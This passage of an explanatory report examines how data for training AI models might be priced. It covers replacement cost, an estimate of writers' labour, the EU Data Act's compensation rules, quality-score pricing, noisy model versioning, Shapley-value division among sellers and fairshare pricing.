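A developer deciding what to pay cares about replacement cost, which is what it would have to spend to collect equally useful data or commission someone else to do so, not what the seller spent. If a perfect replacement costs 6 million dollars, the developer won't pay the seller more than that, even if the seller spent 10 million dollars collecting the data years ago with slower tools. A seller whose records were a free by-product can also charge up to 6 million, provided they are worth that much to the developer.

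The most a developer will pay for a licence rises if a replacement takes time to make. Suppose the data are worth 40 million dollars to the developer now, but only 25 million if they arrive in two years. If a replacement costs 6 million to make, the developer would gain 19 million by making one, so it will pay up to 21 million for a licence today.

Replacement cost may limit what one buyer pays, but the seller's total earnings can still be far above the cost of making the dataset. If ten developers could each replace the dataset for 6 million but prefer to license it at that price, the seller collects 60 million. A new firm could make one replacement and sell it to all ten. But, like the second street photographer, it might expect competition to drive the price close to zero before it recovered its 6 million.

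Measurements of past events, such as Planet Labs' old images, may be impossible to replace. If so, the only limit on the price is what the data are worth to the developer.

### The labour behind language models

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write as much text as each of 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, had trained on. They compared this replacement cost with the cost of each model's training run, taken from earlier estimates of spending on hardware, energy and, for some models, staff.

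They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost of $W$ words in dollars is then

$$\frac{W}{30 \times 60} \times 3.85,$$

or about 2.14 dollars per thousand words. A novel of 70,000 words costs 150 dollars. Kandpal and Raffel chose these figures to be too low, since 30 words a minute leaves almost no time to think. Their method puts the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 85,560 dollars, while its fifteenth edition actually cost 32 million to produce before printing.

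Even so, every model's text cost at least ten times as much as its training run. The ratio was 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also compared ten companies' data bills with their annual revenue. The bill exceeded a tenth of revenue at eight of the companies, and at three of those it exceeded total revenue.

At the same rate, the roughly 15 trillion tokens of public internet text would cost about $24 billion to write. At HarperCollins's price per book, they would cost more than 20 times as much.

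#### Why the estimate is not a market price

Kandpal and Raffel wanted to estimate what developers owe writers, and they treat fair market value as a separate way of valuing data. Their figures probably far understate the work that went into good writing, but they could easily be higher than what developers would pay.

The method charges each developer the full cost of producing its training data, as if no one else used it. But many of the 64 models must have trained on the same web pages, which are non-rival: one developer's use leaves no less for the others. If ten developers split a bill of 24 billion dollars equally, each would pay 2.4 billion. Most of the writers also had other reasons to write, and their work was already online, so developers did not have to pay 3.85 dollars an hour to get it written.

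A developer that had to pay for text would also buy less of it and reuse what it bought. According to research that Kandpal and Raffel cite, training on the same text four times does little harm. The developer would then need to buy only a quarter of the 15 trillion tokens, and the bill would fall from $24 billion to $6 billion. It would presumably also leave out the worst pages, which the method prices at the same rate per word as a textbook.

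The total is an even poorer guide to what any one writer could charge. A developer might pay billions for all of its text if the alternative were having none, but it would hardly notice the loss of one novel.

Kandpal and Raffel consider two objections to paying writers. The first is that one could argue a model learns much as a person does, and a software engineer who earns a promotion after reading a helpful blog post doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. The second is that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train large models. To reduce the burden on small developers, they suggest royalties from a model's revenue instead of payment in advance. Royalties would spread the payments over time, but their size would depend on the model's success rather than the cost of writing.

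### A legal limit in the European Union

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) uses cost to limit what some holders of data may charge. Its rules, which took effect in September 2025, cover data from connected products such as cars, farm machines and fitness devices. A tractor's owner, for example, can tell the manufacturer to share the tractor's data with a software company. The manufacturer must agree to fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but may ask the software company for compensation. Hübler and Skrabal, in *Compensation Disputes Under the Data Act*, compare this to regulated access to power grids.

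The limit depends on who receives the data. Non-profit research organisations and small and medium-sized firms, roughly those with fewer than 250 employees, pay at most the cost of making the data available, which includes formatting, transmission and storage but not collection. Neither group qualifies if it has ties to a larger company. The holder can also charge other recipients a "reasonable" margin, which may reflect what it invested in collecting the data. The margin should be smaller if the holder collected the data for its own business without much investment.

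Small firms therefore pay close to marginal cost. A tractor maker that sells data at that price can still recover the cost of its sensors from tractor sales, but a company that makes a dataset only to sell it might not recover the cost of producing it.

The draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026) deals with several of the difficulties above:

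- **By-products:** A holder should not charge for investments that the price of the product has already covered. It can count equipment that it installed only to collect data for others.
- **Inflated costs:** The costs of making data available must be extra costs that result from a request, and the holder must be able to measure them. It can't pass on sunk costs or ordinary business expenses. The draft warns that holders may try to charge for slow manual processes, and suggests independent auditors where a recipient can't check a confidential calculation.
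- **Value to the recipient:** A holder may ask whether the recipient's use will compete with its own business, but not how much profit the recipient expects. This rules out using a customer's likely profits to justify a higher price.

The Commission's draft faces the same circularity as the five-buyer example, because a manufacturer has to build a data-sharing system before it knows how many firms will use it. The draft suggests dividing the upfront cost by a conservative estimate of that number and adjusting the fee periodically, for instance yearly. In the five-buyer example, a conservative estimate of two gives a price of 50, which attracts two buyers, so a yearly review would give no reason to change the price. The draft also warns against charging early recipients much more than later ones, which makes it harder to correct a first price that was too high. Small firms are exempt from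 these upfront costs, so the larger recipients have to cover them.

The guidelines are not binding on the EU's Court of Justice, and they may change. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft Guidelines for reasonable compensation* (2026) set a deadline of 20 February for comments. In August 2026 the Commission's *Commission launches Data Act legal helpdesk* still listed the final version as planned. The Act is also under revision. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) describes amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

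#### Does the limit reach training data?

Almost none of the deals that developers have signed for training data fall under these rules. The compensation limits apply only where EU law, or national law based on it, obliges a company to share data, so they don't cover voluntary deals. The Act's access rights wouldn't cover News Corp's archive anyway, because they exclude text, audio and video content. The Act cancels some unfair terms that one company imposes on another, but this protection doesn't cover excessive prices.

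The main exception is a developer that needs machine data, for example to train a model that predicts when tractors will break down. It can ask farmers to have their records sent to it, and a small firm pays only the cost of supplying them. The developer may not use the records to build a competing tractor. The largest online platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers and which include Google's parent company and Meta, can't receive data this way.

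Each request has to come from the machine's user, so a developer that wants data from ten thousand separately owned tractors must persuade ten thousand owners to make one. The manufacturer may already hold all those records in one place, but the Act doesn't require it to sell them as a single dataset, or limit the price if it chooses to.

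## Can the price follow the quality of the data?

Two datasets can cost the same to make but differ greatly in quality as training material, for example because one company's doctors labelled more carefully than the other's. Quality-based pricing charges for that difference. The seller or an outside checker scores the dataset on several properties, and a formula turns the scores into a price. The method looks attractive because most of the scores can be worked out from the files, whereas a developer's willingness to pay is hidden.

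### Four properties and how to measure them

The properties that come up most often are accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. For a set of chest X-rays that doctors have labelled, they might mean the following:

| Property | Example of a flaw | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the records match the facts | The label on a pneumonia patient's X-ray is "healthy" | Specialists relabel a random sample and count the errors |
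| Completeness: nothing needed is missing | A third of the records lack the patient's age | A program counts the empty fields |
| Consistency: the records follow the same rules | Two hospitals use different names for the same finding | A program looks for conflicting entries, or two doctors label the same images |
| Timeliness: the data are recent enough | The images come from scanners that hospitals have replaced | The checker notes the age of the records and how often the seller updates them |

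Accuracy is the most expensive of these to measure, but a sample is enough. If specialists relabel 400 images out of 100,000 and find 40 errors, the error rate in the whole set is about 10 percent, give or take 3 points. The check fails if the specialists tend to make the same mistakes as the original doctors.

### From scores to a price

The simplest formula gives each property a weight. If $q_i$ is the score for property $i$ on a scale from 0 to 100, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the overall score and the price are

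$$S = \sum_i w_i q_i, \qquad \text{price} = kS,$$

where $k$ is the number of dollars per point. *Dynamic Data Pricing* (2025) describes a 2019 method of this type, by Yang and colleagues, that scores accuracy, completeness and redundancy.

Heckman, Boehmer and colleagues (2015), in *A Pricing Model for Data Markets*, wanted a standard formula because sellers were setting prices that buyers had no means of judging. They argued that this hurt both sides, since sellers couldn't price well either, and hoped that a common method would even let companies list datasets as assets on their balance sheets. Their formula is

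$$\text{price} = \text{fixed cost} + \sum_i w_i \cdot \text{factor}_i,$$

with factors such as the data's age, volume and accuracy, and how regularly new data arrive. Here each weight is an amount of money. Suppose the fixed cost is 20,000 dollars, each percentage point of accuracy adds 500, each record adds 10 cents and each year of age takes off 5,000. A set of 100,000 images that is two years old and 90 percent accurate then costs 65,000 dollars.

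Because the formula adds the factors together, it still gives a price of $45,000 when the labels are yes-or-no answers and only half of them are right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Multiplying some of the factors instead would avoid this, but the formula would be harder to explain.

Estimating the weights is the bigger problem. Pei notes, as do Cong and colleagues, that this is hard because many datasets have no public price. Where prices do exist, an analyst can fit the weights to past sales, but the fitted weights will reflect the sellers' market power. If a monopolist had charged twice as much for every dataset, the fitted weights would be twice as high.

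The alternative is to choose the weights by judgement, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Suppose a developer is comparing two collections of medical questions and answers, an older archive that experts checked carefully and a newer, rougher feed:

| | Archive | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 80 |
| Completeness | 90 | 80 |
| Consistency | 90 | 80 |
| Timeliness | 40 | 95 |
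| **Overall score with weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent** | 87 | 81.5 |
| **Overall score with weights of 20, 20, 20 and 40 percent** | 71 | 86 |

At 1,000 dollars a point, the archive costs 5,500 dollars more than the feed with the first set of weights and 15,000 dollars less with the second. The right set depends on what the developer is building. Anatomy changes very little, so a developer whose program teaches it would want weights like the first set. A developer whose program gives advice on drugs would prefer the second, because that advice goes out of date. A seller that publishes the four scores separately lets each developer apply its own weights, but the seller still has to decide what to charge.

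### Yu and Zhang's monopoly model

Yu and Zhang (2017) avoid a common set of weights by letting a monopolist sell several versions of a dataset, each with its own level of every property. Zhang, Beltrán and Liu (2023), in *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces*, describe buyers who expect different levels of quality in each dimension. The model has two levels:

1. The seller chooses which versions to make and what to charge for each, aiming for the highest profit.
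2. Each buyer looks at this menu and picks the version that leaves it best off after paying.

The seller has to predict the buyers' choices before it sets its prices. Mathematicians call this a bi-level problem because the seller's optimisation problem includes the solution to the buyers' optimisation problem.

Higher quality also costs the seller more. According to *A Survey on Data Markets*, Yu and Zhang tried two kinds of cost. In one, the cost rises linearly with each quality level. In the other, the level of one property affects the cost of another. For example, filling gaps in a dataset leaves more entries to check for accuracy.

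Changing one price can make buyers choose a different version, so the seller must recalculate every buyer's choice for each menu it considers. Finding the best menu is NP-hard, and Yu and Zhang used a genetic algorithm to search for good ones. The algorithm starts with many candidate menus, keeps the most profitable, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. It usually finds a good menu but can't guarantee the best one.

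The lesson that Zhang and colleagues draw from the model is that a seller can separate its customers better, and earn more, by treating quality as several dimensions. A small example shows why. The anatomy and drug developers value three versions of a dataset as follows:

| Version | Worth to anatomy developer | Worth to drug developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and current | 100 | 60 |
| Current but less accurate | 40 | 50 |
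| Old and less accurate | 30 | 10 |

If the seller offers only the best version, it charges 60, both developers buy, and it earns 120. Adding the version that is worse in both respects would reduce revenue to 90. The drug developer would pay only 10 for it, and the anatomy developer would gain 20 by buying it at that price, so the seller could charge at most 80 for the best version. If the seller instead lowers only the accuracy, it can charge 50 for the cheaper version and 100 for the best one. Revenue rises to 150 because the anatomy developer would gain nothing by buying the cheaper version at 50.

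Buyers lose from this change. The anatomy developer had a surplus of 40 under the single price and now has none. The drug developer gets worse data and still has no surplus.

Selling more versions doesn't always bring in more money. *Optimal versioning and pricing of information products* studies a similar bi-level model for information goods in general. Two versions earned more than one if customers' valuations had something in common, but a middle version took sales from the other two and added no profit.

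In Yu and Zhang's model, quality determines only what the seller offers, and buyers' willingness to pay determines the prices, although surveys classify the model as quality-based pricing. In the example, the extra accuracy costs 50 but is worth 60 to one developer and 10 to the other. Cong and colleagues point out that the model also assumes buyers' demands and maximum prices are public. A seller that knew this much could set its prices from demand without scoring the data's quality.

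### Discounts for worse copies

A seller can also let the buyer name a price, then adjust the quality of the data to match. *Modern Data Pricing Models* (Miao, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which a buyer who offers the full price gets the exact data, while one who offers less gets a copy with random errors. The lower the offer, the larger the errors tend to be. A related scheme leaves out part of the data instead of adding errors.

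Random errors create a loophole, because a buyer can combine several bad copies into a good one. Cong and colleagues give the example of a seller that charges 50 dollars for an answer with a variance of 1 and 5 dollars for an answer with a variance of 5. Averaging five of the cheap answers also gives a variance of 1, for 25 dollars. The seller can close the loophole by making the price inversely proportional to the variance. If an answer with variance $v$ costs $c/v$, then $m$ answers with variance $mv$ cost

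$$m \cdot \frac{c}{mv} = \frac{c}{v},$$

which is exactly the price of the better answer.

The same trick works on labels. If each copy has its own random errors in 20 percent of its yes-or-no labels, a majority vote over five copies is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. A seller of datasets can prevent this more easily, by putting the same errors in every copy. Either way, a quality-based price list has to account for what buyers can do by combining purchases, as well as the quality of each one.

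### The same score for every buyer

A quality score that leaves out the buyer's task can be high for data that are useless to that buyer. X-rays of adults might score 95 on every property but do little for a developer whose model will examine newborns. The score also leaves out what the buyer already has, although that difference made the same 100 records worth 500,000 dollars to one imaginary buyer and 50,000 to another. Miao and colleagues object that quality reflects only part of the value of data. One remedy is to combine the score with a measure of usefulness to the buyer, as *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (2025) does in a model of bargaining between alliances, but then the seller again needs information about each buyer.

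Someone must also open the files to score them. A seller that scores its own data has a reason to inflate the scores, and a buyer that gets full access no longer needs to pay. An independent auditor could score the data on the seller's premises and publish only the results. Such audits are probably the best argument for scores, because relabelling 400 images costs far less than training a model, one audit serves every buyer, and buyers can compare datasets from different sellers if the auditor uses the same tests. In the earlier market where developers couldn't tell datasets worth 100,000 dollars from those worth 20,000, even a rough audit might keep the owners of the more valuable datasets from leaving.

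Paying sellers by score gives them a reason to raise the score in the easiest way. If a third of the X-rays lack the patient's age, the seller can fill every gap with a guess and raise completeness to 100 percent without adding any information. The auditor would then have to check the new entries for accuracy too.

Even an honest score doesn't limit what a monopolist can charge. The five buyers in the earlier example, who value one dataset at between 10 and 100, all see the same score. If it is 80 out of 100, a seller that wants the monopoly price of 70 can charge 0.875 per point. If there were several sellers, buyers could compare prices per point and switch, but a monopolist's buyers have no other seller to switch to. Dawex's *What factors should I consider when assessing the value of my data*, a guide from a data marketplace, includes questions for sellers about completeness, reliability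 and how many other organisations could supply the same information. The last question concerns market power rather than quality, and a formula that awards points for rarity would build the monopolist's mark-up into the score.

A regulator could fix the price per point of a quality score, but it would have to base that price on costs or on buyers' willingness to pay. Scores seem more useful for holding a monopolist to its promises. For example, a contract could cut the price by 2 percent for every percentage point that accuracy falls below 95 percent, or require the seller of a three-year feed to keep it up to date.

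### Do high scores lead to better models?

The best evidence comes from developers of language models, who score enormous numbers of web pages to decide which to train on. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains the usual method. A developer collects a small set of texts that it considers good and trains a program to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The program scores every page, and the developer keeps the top fraction. Choosing the good texts is a judgement, like choosing the weights. The study also found that the method favours the good texts that are furthest from ordinary pages, so a high score partly reflects how unusual a page is.

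Filtering by score helps in many cases. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports on a German-first language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Versions trained on text that simple filters rejected still learned something, but they did worst on German tasks, and versions trained on text that passed did considerably better. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which also covers German, found that several passes over a small, high-quality selection consistently beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered collection. The model was still improving after seven passes. These results support a higher price per page for high-scoring text.

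But the advantage can disappear when the developer has more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a free copy of much of the web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of the tokens. They trained models of several sizes on each version, some for many passes, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text.

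As the amount of computing rose, the unfiltered sample went from the worst choice to the best. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it looked unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training.

Mohri and colleagues also added junk, including web pages with their words in random order. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can apparently learn from that.

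The German results are consistent with this, because *Repetition over Diversity* gave the larger collection only one pass, while Mohri and colleagues kept training until the gains levelled off or they ran out of computing power. Few developers can do the same with the whole web. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens might overtake a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. By their rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a 100-trillion-parameter model for about seven passes through the pool. Most buyers of general text will therefore benefit from filters for some time.

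Mohri and colleagues warn that false statements written in the style of good sources could still do harm, and a score that rewards style would miss them. The experiments also used general web text, so they are weak evidence about labelled data. This is because a wrong label on an X-ray teaches the model the wrong answer, while a scrambled web page still contains some information about language.

For general text, the value of an extra quality point depends on the buyer's computing budget. The strictest filter kept only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens. A seller that prices by score would charge a lot for those tokens and little for the rest. That might suit a developer with a small model. But a developer that can afford long training would do better with the whole collection and could buy the low-scoring part cheaply, so the seller would be giving its largest discount to the buyers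 most able to pay.

Buyers can also filter text themselves. Mohri and colleagues used published code for their filters, so a developer that can buy the raw text has no reason to pay more for a filtered copy than the price of the raw text plus the cost of running the filter. But no free program can reliably replace a specialist's diagnosis, so a seller can charge much more for accurate expert labels. An auditor can check their accuracy by having other specialists relabel a sample.

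## Can the price follow what the data are worth to the buyer?

A quality score is the same for every buyer, even when one would pay ten times as much as another. Under demand-based pricing, each buyer instead pays a share of what the data are worth to them, estimated by measuring how much the data improve their model and converting that improvement into money.

### From accuracy to money

A logistics company that forecasts demand usually knows what its forecasting mistakes cost. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) gives the example of a company that loses 10,000 dollars a week when it has 10 percent too much or too little capacity, so it might offer 1,000 dollars for each percentage point of accuracy. If records of foot traffic in shops raise its accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they are worth 6,000 dollars to it.

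This calculation assumes that every point of accuracy is worth the same. Rescaling the measure can correct for some exceptions. For example, a model can answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly by guessing, so Agarwal and colleagues would count 50 percent accuracy as zero and 100 percent as one. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes buyers that need a different conversion from accuracy to value. A developer competing in a public ranking may gain nothing until its score passes a threshold, and a few false records could cost a medical developer more than all the correct ones earn it.

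The data's value to the buyer, 6,000 dollars, is only the upper end of the range of prices that both sides could accept, as in a bilateral monopoly. A contract could set the price at a tenth of the gain or at nine tenths, and measuring the gain more precisely would not help anyone choose between them. More precision could even hurt the buyer, because a seller without rivals would learn how much it can charge.

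### Selling noisier copies of a model

Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018), in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, propose selling trained models instead of data, at prices that depend on the model's accuracy. A broker handles the sale:

1. The seller gives the broker the dataset, along with market research on how many buyers want each level of accuracy and what they would pay for it.
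2. The broker trains the best model it can on the data.
3. A buyer chooses a type of model and a measure of error, and the broker shows it a price for each level of error.
4. The buyer picks one of these offers, or names the most it will pay or the largest error it will accept.
5. The broker adds random noise to the numbers that make up the model, with more noise for a lower price, and delivers the result.

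The method is a form of versioning, and the broker trains each type of model only once, because adding noise takes almost no computing.

A buyer could try to average several cheap versions into a good one, as with the noisy answers in the previous section. Economists call this kind of saving arbitrage. Let $x$ be the precision of a version, meaning one divided by the variance of its noise. A buyer that combines versions with precisions $x$ and $y$ in the best way gets one with precision $x + y$. Chen and colleagues prove that a price list $p$ rules out arbitrage exactly when

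$$p(x + y) \le p(x) + p(y) \quad\text{and}\quad p(x) \le p(y) \text{ whenever } x \le y.$$

This condition means that a better version never costs less than a worse one, and never costs more than a set of worse ones that can be combined to match it. The rule from the previous section, a price inversely proportional to the variance, meets this condition. So does a price list on which doubling the precision raises the price but less than doubles it.

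The worked example has four versions, with precisions of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose each version has one buyer, and these buyers value their versions at 100, 150, 280 and 350 respectively.

| Pricing rule | Prices of the four versions | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full value, if buyers couldn't combine versions | 100, 150, 280, 350 | 880 |
| Best prices without arbitrage | 100, 150, 250, 300 | 800 |
| Best prices if the price per unit of precision can't rise | 100, 150, 225, 300 | 775 |
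| Best single price | 280 for any version | 560 |

Charging each buyer full value fails because the third buyer could combine the first two versions for 250, and the fourth could combine two copies of the second version for 300.

Finding the best price list is again computationally hard when there are many versions. Chen and colleagues therefore add the stricter rule in the third row, that the price per unit of precision never rises as precision increases. Every list that follows this rule is arbitrage-free, and the best of them earns at least half as much as the best arbitrage-free list overall.

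Their algorithm finds that list by weighing each sale against the limit it puts on later prices. Charging the second buyer its full 150 sets a rate of 75 per unit, which limits the third and fourth versions to 225 and 300. Pricing that buyer out keeps the limit at 100 per unit, so the later versions can sell for 280 and 350. The last three versions bring in 675 if the second buyer is served and 630 if it is priced out, so the algorithm serves it. For $n$ versions, it needs only about $n^2$ such comparisons.

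Chen and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model. Errors fell steadily as they reduced the noise, and revenue was up to 81 times that of simpler pricing rules. But they chose the buyers' values and demand themselves, so that figure does not show what real customers would pay. They leave neural networks to future work. Buyers also get a finished model, which is of little use to a developer that wants to train its own model on data from several sources.

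The method does little to restrain a monopolist, because it is designed to maximise the seller's revenue. Under the best prices in the table, the four buyers together keep 80 of the 880 their models are worth, and only because they could have combined versions. Chen and colleagues note that when each increase in precision adds less value than the last, full-value prices already rule out arbitrage. The seller can then take the entire gain. Diminishing returns are common in machine learning, so this is probably the usual case. Real buyers might keep somewhat more, because the pricing model assumes that each wants one particular version and never settles for a cheaper one.

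### Dividing the money among sellers

If several sellers' data went into one model, someone also has to decide how much of the payment each of them gets. The most popular rule in research is the Shapley value, which pays each seller its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the sellers could have joined. With $n$ sellers in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the worth of a model trained on the data of the group $S$, seller $i$ receives

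$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose seller 1 has a unique dataset, while sellers 2 and 3 have the same dataset as each other. Either dataset alone is worth 40 to the buyer, and the two together are worth 100.

| Order of joining | Seller 1 adds | Seller 2 adds | Seller 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
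| 1, 3, 2 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| **Average** | **53.3** | **23.3** | **23.3** |

Seller 1 gets more than twice as much as either of the others, although its data alone are worth no more than theirs. *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, by Sim, Xu and Low, lists this kind of reward for exclusive data among the properties a valuation may reasonably have.

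The Shapley value is the only rule that always pays out the whole sum, pays equally for equal contributions, pays nothing for useless data, and gives the same total whether it values two tasks together or separately. A simpler rule, leave-one-out, pays each seller what the model would lose without that seller's data. Here it pays 60 to seller 1 and nothing to the others, because each of them has a duplicate. Sim and colleagues consider this treatment of duplicates a basic flaw.

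But leave-one-out gives the buyer the same result as competition would. If the three sellers set their own prices, sellers 2 and 3 would undercut each other until their data cost almost nothing, and seller 1 could then charge 60, leaving the buyer with 40. If the buyer instead pays 100 for the sellers to divide by the Shapley value, it keeps nothing.

The rule could also count the buyer as a contributor, since the data earn nothing without a buyer. The buyer would then keep 55 in this example, or half of the gain if it faced a single seller. But a monopolist has no reason to accept that split if it can get more by naming a price.

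#### The copying problem

Paying sellers their Shapley value gives them a reason to pose as several sellers. If seller 2 enters a copy of its data under another name, the market appears to contain three sellers of the same data. Each of the three receives 15, so seller 2 collects 30 instead of 23.3, while seller 3's payment falls to 15 and seller 1's rises slightly to 55. The copy doesn't improve the model, and the buyer still pays 100.

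Paying equal amounts for equal data makes copying profitable when the marketplace can't tell who owns which dataset. If two sellers have identical data, each receives half the money. If one then adds a copy, the marketplace pays a third for each of the three datasets, so the copier gets two thirds. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the money and make copying unprofitable.

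### A marketplace that runs the whole sale

Agarwal and colleagues designed a marketplace that combines pricing with a defence against copies. Buyers arrive one at a time, and the marketplace deals with each as follows:

1. It sets a price per unit of accuracy before the buyer arrives.
2. The buyer brings a prediction task, such as next month's demand for its goods, and bids an amount per unit of accuracy.
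3. If the bid is at least the price, the marketplace uses the sellers' data as they are. If the bid is lower, it adds noise to the data, and adds more the further the bid falls short.
4. It trains a model, gives the buyer the predictions and charges for the improvement in accuracy.
5. It divides the money among the sellers and updates the price.

The buyer doesn't have to know which sellers' data would help, and it never receives the data.

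The payment formula gives buyers a reason to bid what accuracy is really worth to them. Write $G(z)$ for the accuracy that a bid of $z$ would get. A buyer that bids $b$ pays

$$b\,G(b) - \int_0^b G(z)\,dz.$$

Suppose the data can add 10 percentage points, the price is 1,000 dollars a point, and a bid below 1,000 gets a proportionate share of the points. The table shows the results for a buyer that values a point at 600 dollars:

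| Bid | Points gained | Worth to the buyer | Payment | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1,800 | 450 | 1,350 |
| 600 | 6 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The buyer gains the most by bidding honestly. A buyer that values each point at 2,000 dollars also pays 5,000 dollars for all ten points, which leaves it with a net gain of 15,000 dollars.

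The marketplace chooses its price from a list of candidates. After each sale, it calculates what every candidate would have earned from that buyer and becomes more likely to use those that would have earned more. As the number of buyers grows, the average revenue approaches that of the best fixed price. If the two buyers in the example were typical, the marketplace would come to charge more. At 2,000 dollars a point, it would earn 10,900 dollars from the pair instead of 6,800, although the poorer buyer would get only three points.

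This design removes the protection buyers get from competition between sellers. Agarwal and colleagues observe that, for pricing, the marketplace is equivalent to a single seller that owns all the data and maximises revenue. Two photographers selling photos of the same streets would no longer undercut each other, because neither would set a price.

Buyers keep some of their gain, partly because the marketplace doesn't know their values in advance and partly because of how it adds noise. Under the proportionate rule in the example, it can take at most half of a buyer's gain. But if it gave nothing to anyone who bid below the price, and all its customers valued a point at 600 dollars, it could charge 600 dollars a point and take the whole gain. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which way of degrading the data would earn the most, which a monopolist running the marketplace would want to know.

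#### The penalty for similar data

To discourage copying, the marketplace multiplies each seller's Shapley payment by

$$e^{-\lambda \sum_j s_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how similar seller $i$'s data are to seller $j$'s, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for identical data. Agarwal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the natural logarithm of 2, so that each exact duplicate halves the payment. In the three-seller example, with the unique data counted as unrelated to the rest, sellers 2 and 3 then receive 11.7 each. If seller 2 enters a copy, each of its identities receives 3.75, for a total of 7.5, so copying no longer pays.

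This defence also takes money from honest sellers. Sellers 2 and 3 lose half their payments even if neither has copied anything, and 23.3 of the 100 goes to none of the sellers. A copy also cuts seller 3's payment from 11.7 to 3.75, so a seller could make its rival lose 7.9 by giving up 4.2 itself. The penalty widens the gap between a seller with exclusive data and the other sellers, because it doesn't reduce the exclusive seller's payment.

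### Fairshare pricing for language models

Zhang and colleagues apply demand-based pricing to language models. They have in mind people who write or label examples for low pay, and they want a price that keeps these sellers in the market. Every buyer and seller sees a score for how much each dataset would improve each buyer's model.

One way to calculate the score is to compare two gradients. A gradient is a list of the small changes to a model's parameters that would help it most with a given example. One gradient comes from the training example for sale and the other from a question typical of the buyer's task. If the two point in similar directions, training on the example should also help with the task. This method doesn't require a full training run.

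Each buyer converts the scores into money and, within its budget, chooses the collection of datasets that leaves it best off after paying. A seller predicts these choices by working out the most each buyer would pay for its dataset, which is the smaller of what the dataset adds to the buyer's other options and what is left of the buyer's budget. The seller then charges the most profitable price. Zhang and colleagues prove that this "fairshare" price always equals the most that some buyer would pay.

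For a dataset with no rivals, this is the monopoly price. In the five-buyer example it would be 70, which excludes three buyers. With one buyer and one seller, the formula is

$$p^* = \min(u, b),$$

where $u$ is what the data are worth to the buyer and $b$ is its budget. If the data are worth 2 and the budget is 1, the price is 1 and the buyer keeps 1. If the budget is 2, the buyer keeps nothing. The only limit on the seller is how much money the buyer has. Zhang and colleagues also describe a royalty version, in which the seller receives a share of the buyer's future gain, but there too the seller chooses the share that earns it the most.

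#### Why a buyer might accept this price

Zhang and colleagues argue that paying less would hurt buyers in the end because underpaid sellers leave. In their simulations, a seller paid half the fairshare price has a 50 percent chance of staying for another round, so after five rounds it has a 3 percent chance of still being there. They prove that the fairshare price is the best one for the buyer too, provided that

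$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1 + L\,(u - p^*)}.$$

The discount factor $\delta$, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the buyer values a gain one round later compared with the same gain today, and $L$ measures how strongly underpayment drives the seller away.

This condition fails when the price equals the buyer's whole gain, the case that matters most with a monopolist. Then $u - p^*$ is zero and the discount factor would have to be 1, meaning the buyer doesn't mind waiting at all. With a discount factor of 0.95, a buyer that gains 2 a round and has a budget of 1 is better off paying the full price of 1, because it keeps 1 in every round, worth 20 in total. If its budget is 2, paying the full price leaves it with no gain in any round, so it would do better to pay nothing once, gain 2 and lose the seller.

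The model also assumes that sellers leave when they get less than the highest price they could have charged, even if they still make a profit. A labeller might leave for a better job, but a forum whose posts cost it almost nothing to supply would be giving up profit by leaving. If sellers left only when the price fell below their costs, a patient buyer would have no reason to pay much more than those costs.

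#### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues simulated a market with two buyers and ten sellers over 100 rounds. Each seller offered 300 new examples each round. The examples came from MathQA and GSM8K (mathematics problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The buyers' models were small, with 410 million to about a billion parameters. One buyer had a larger budget than the other.

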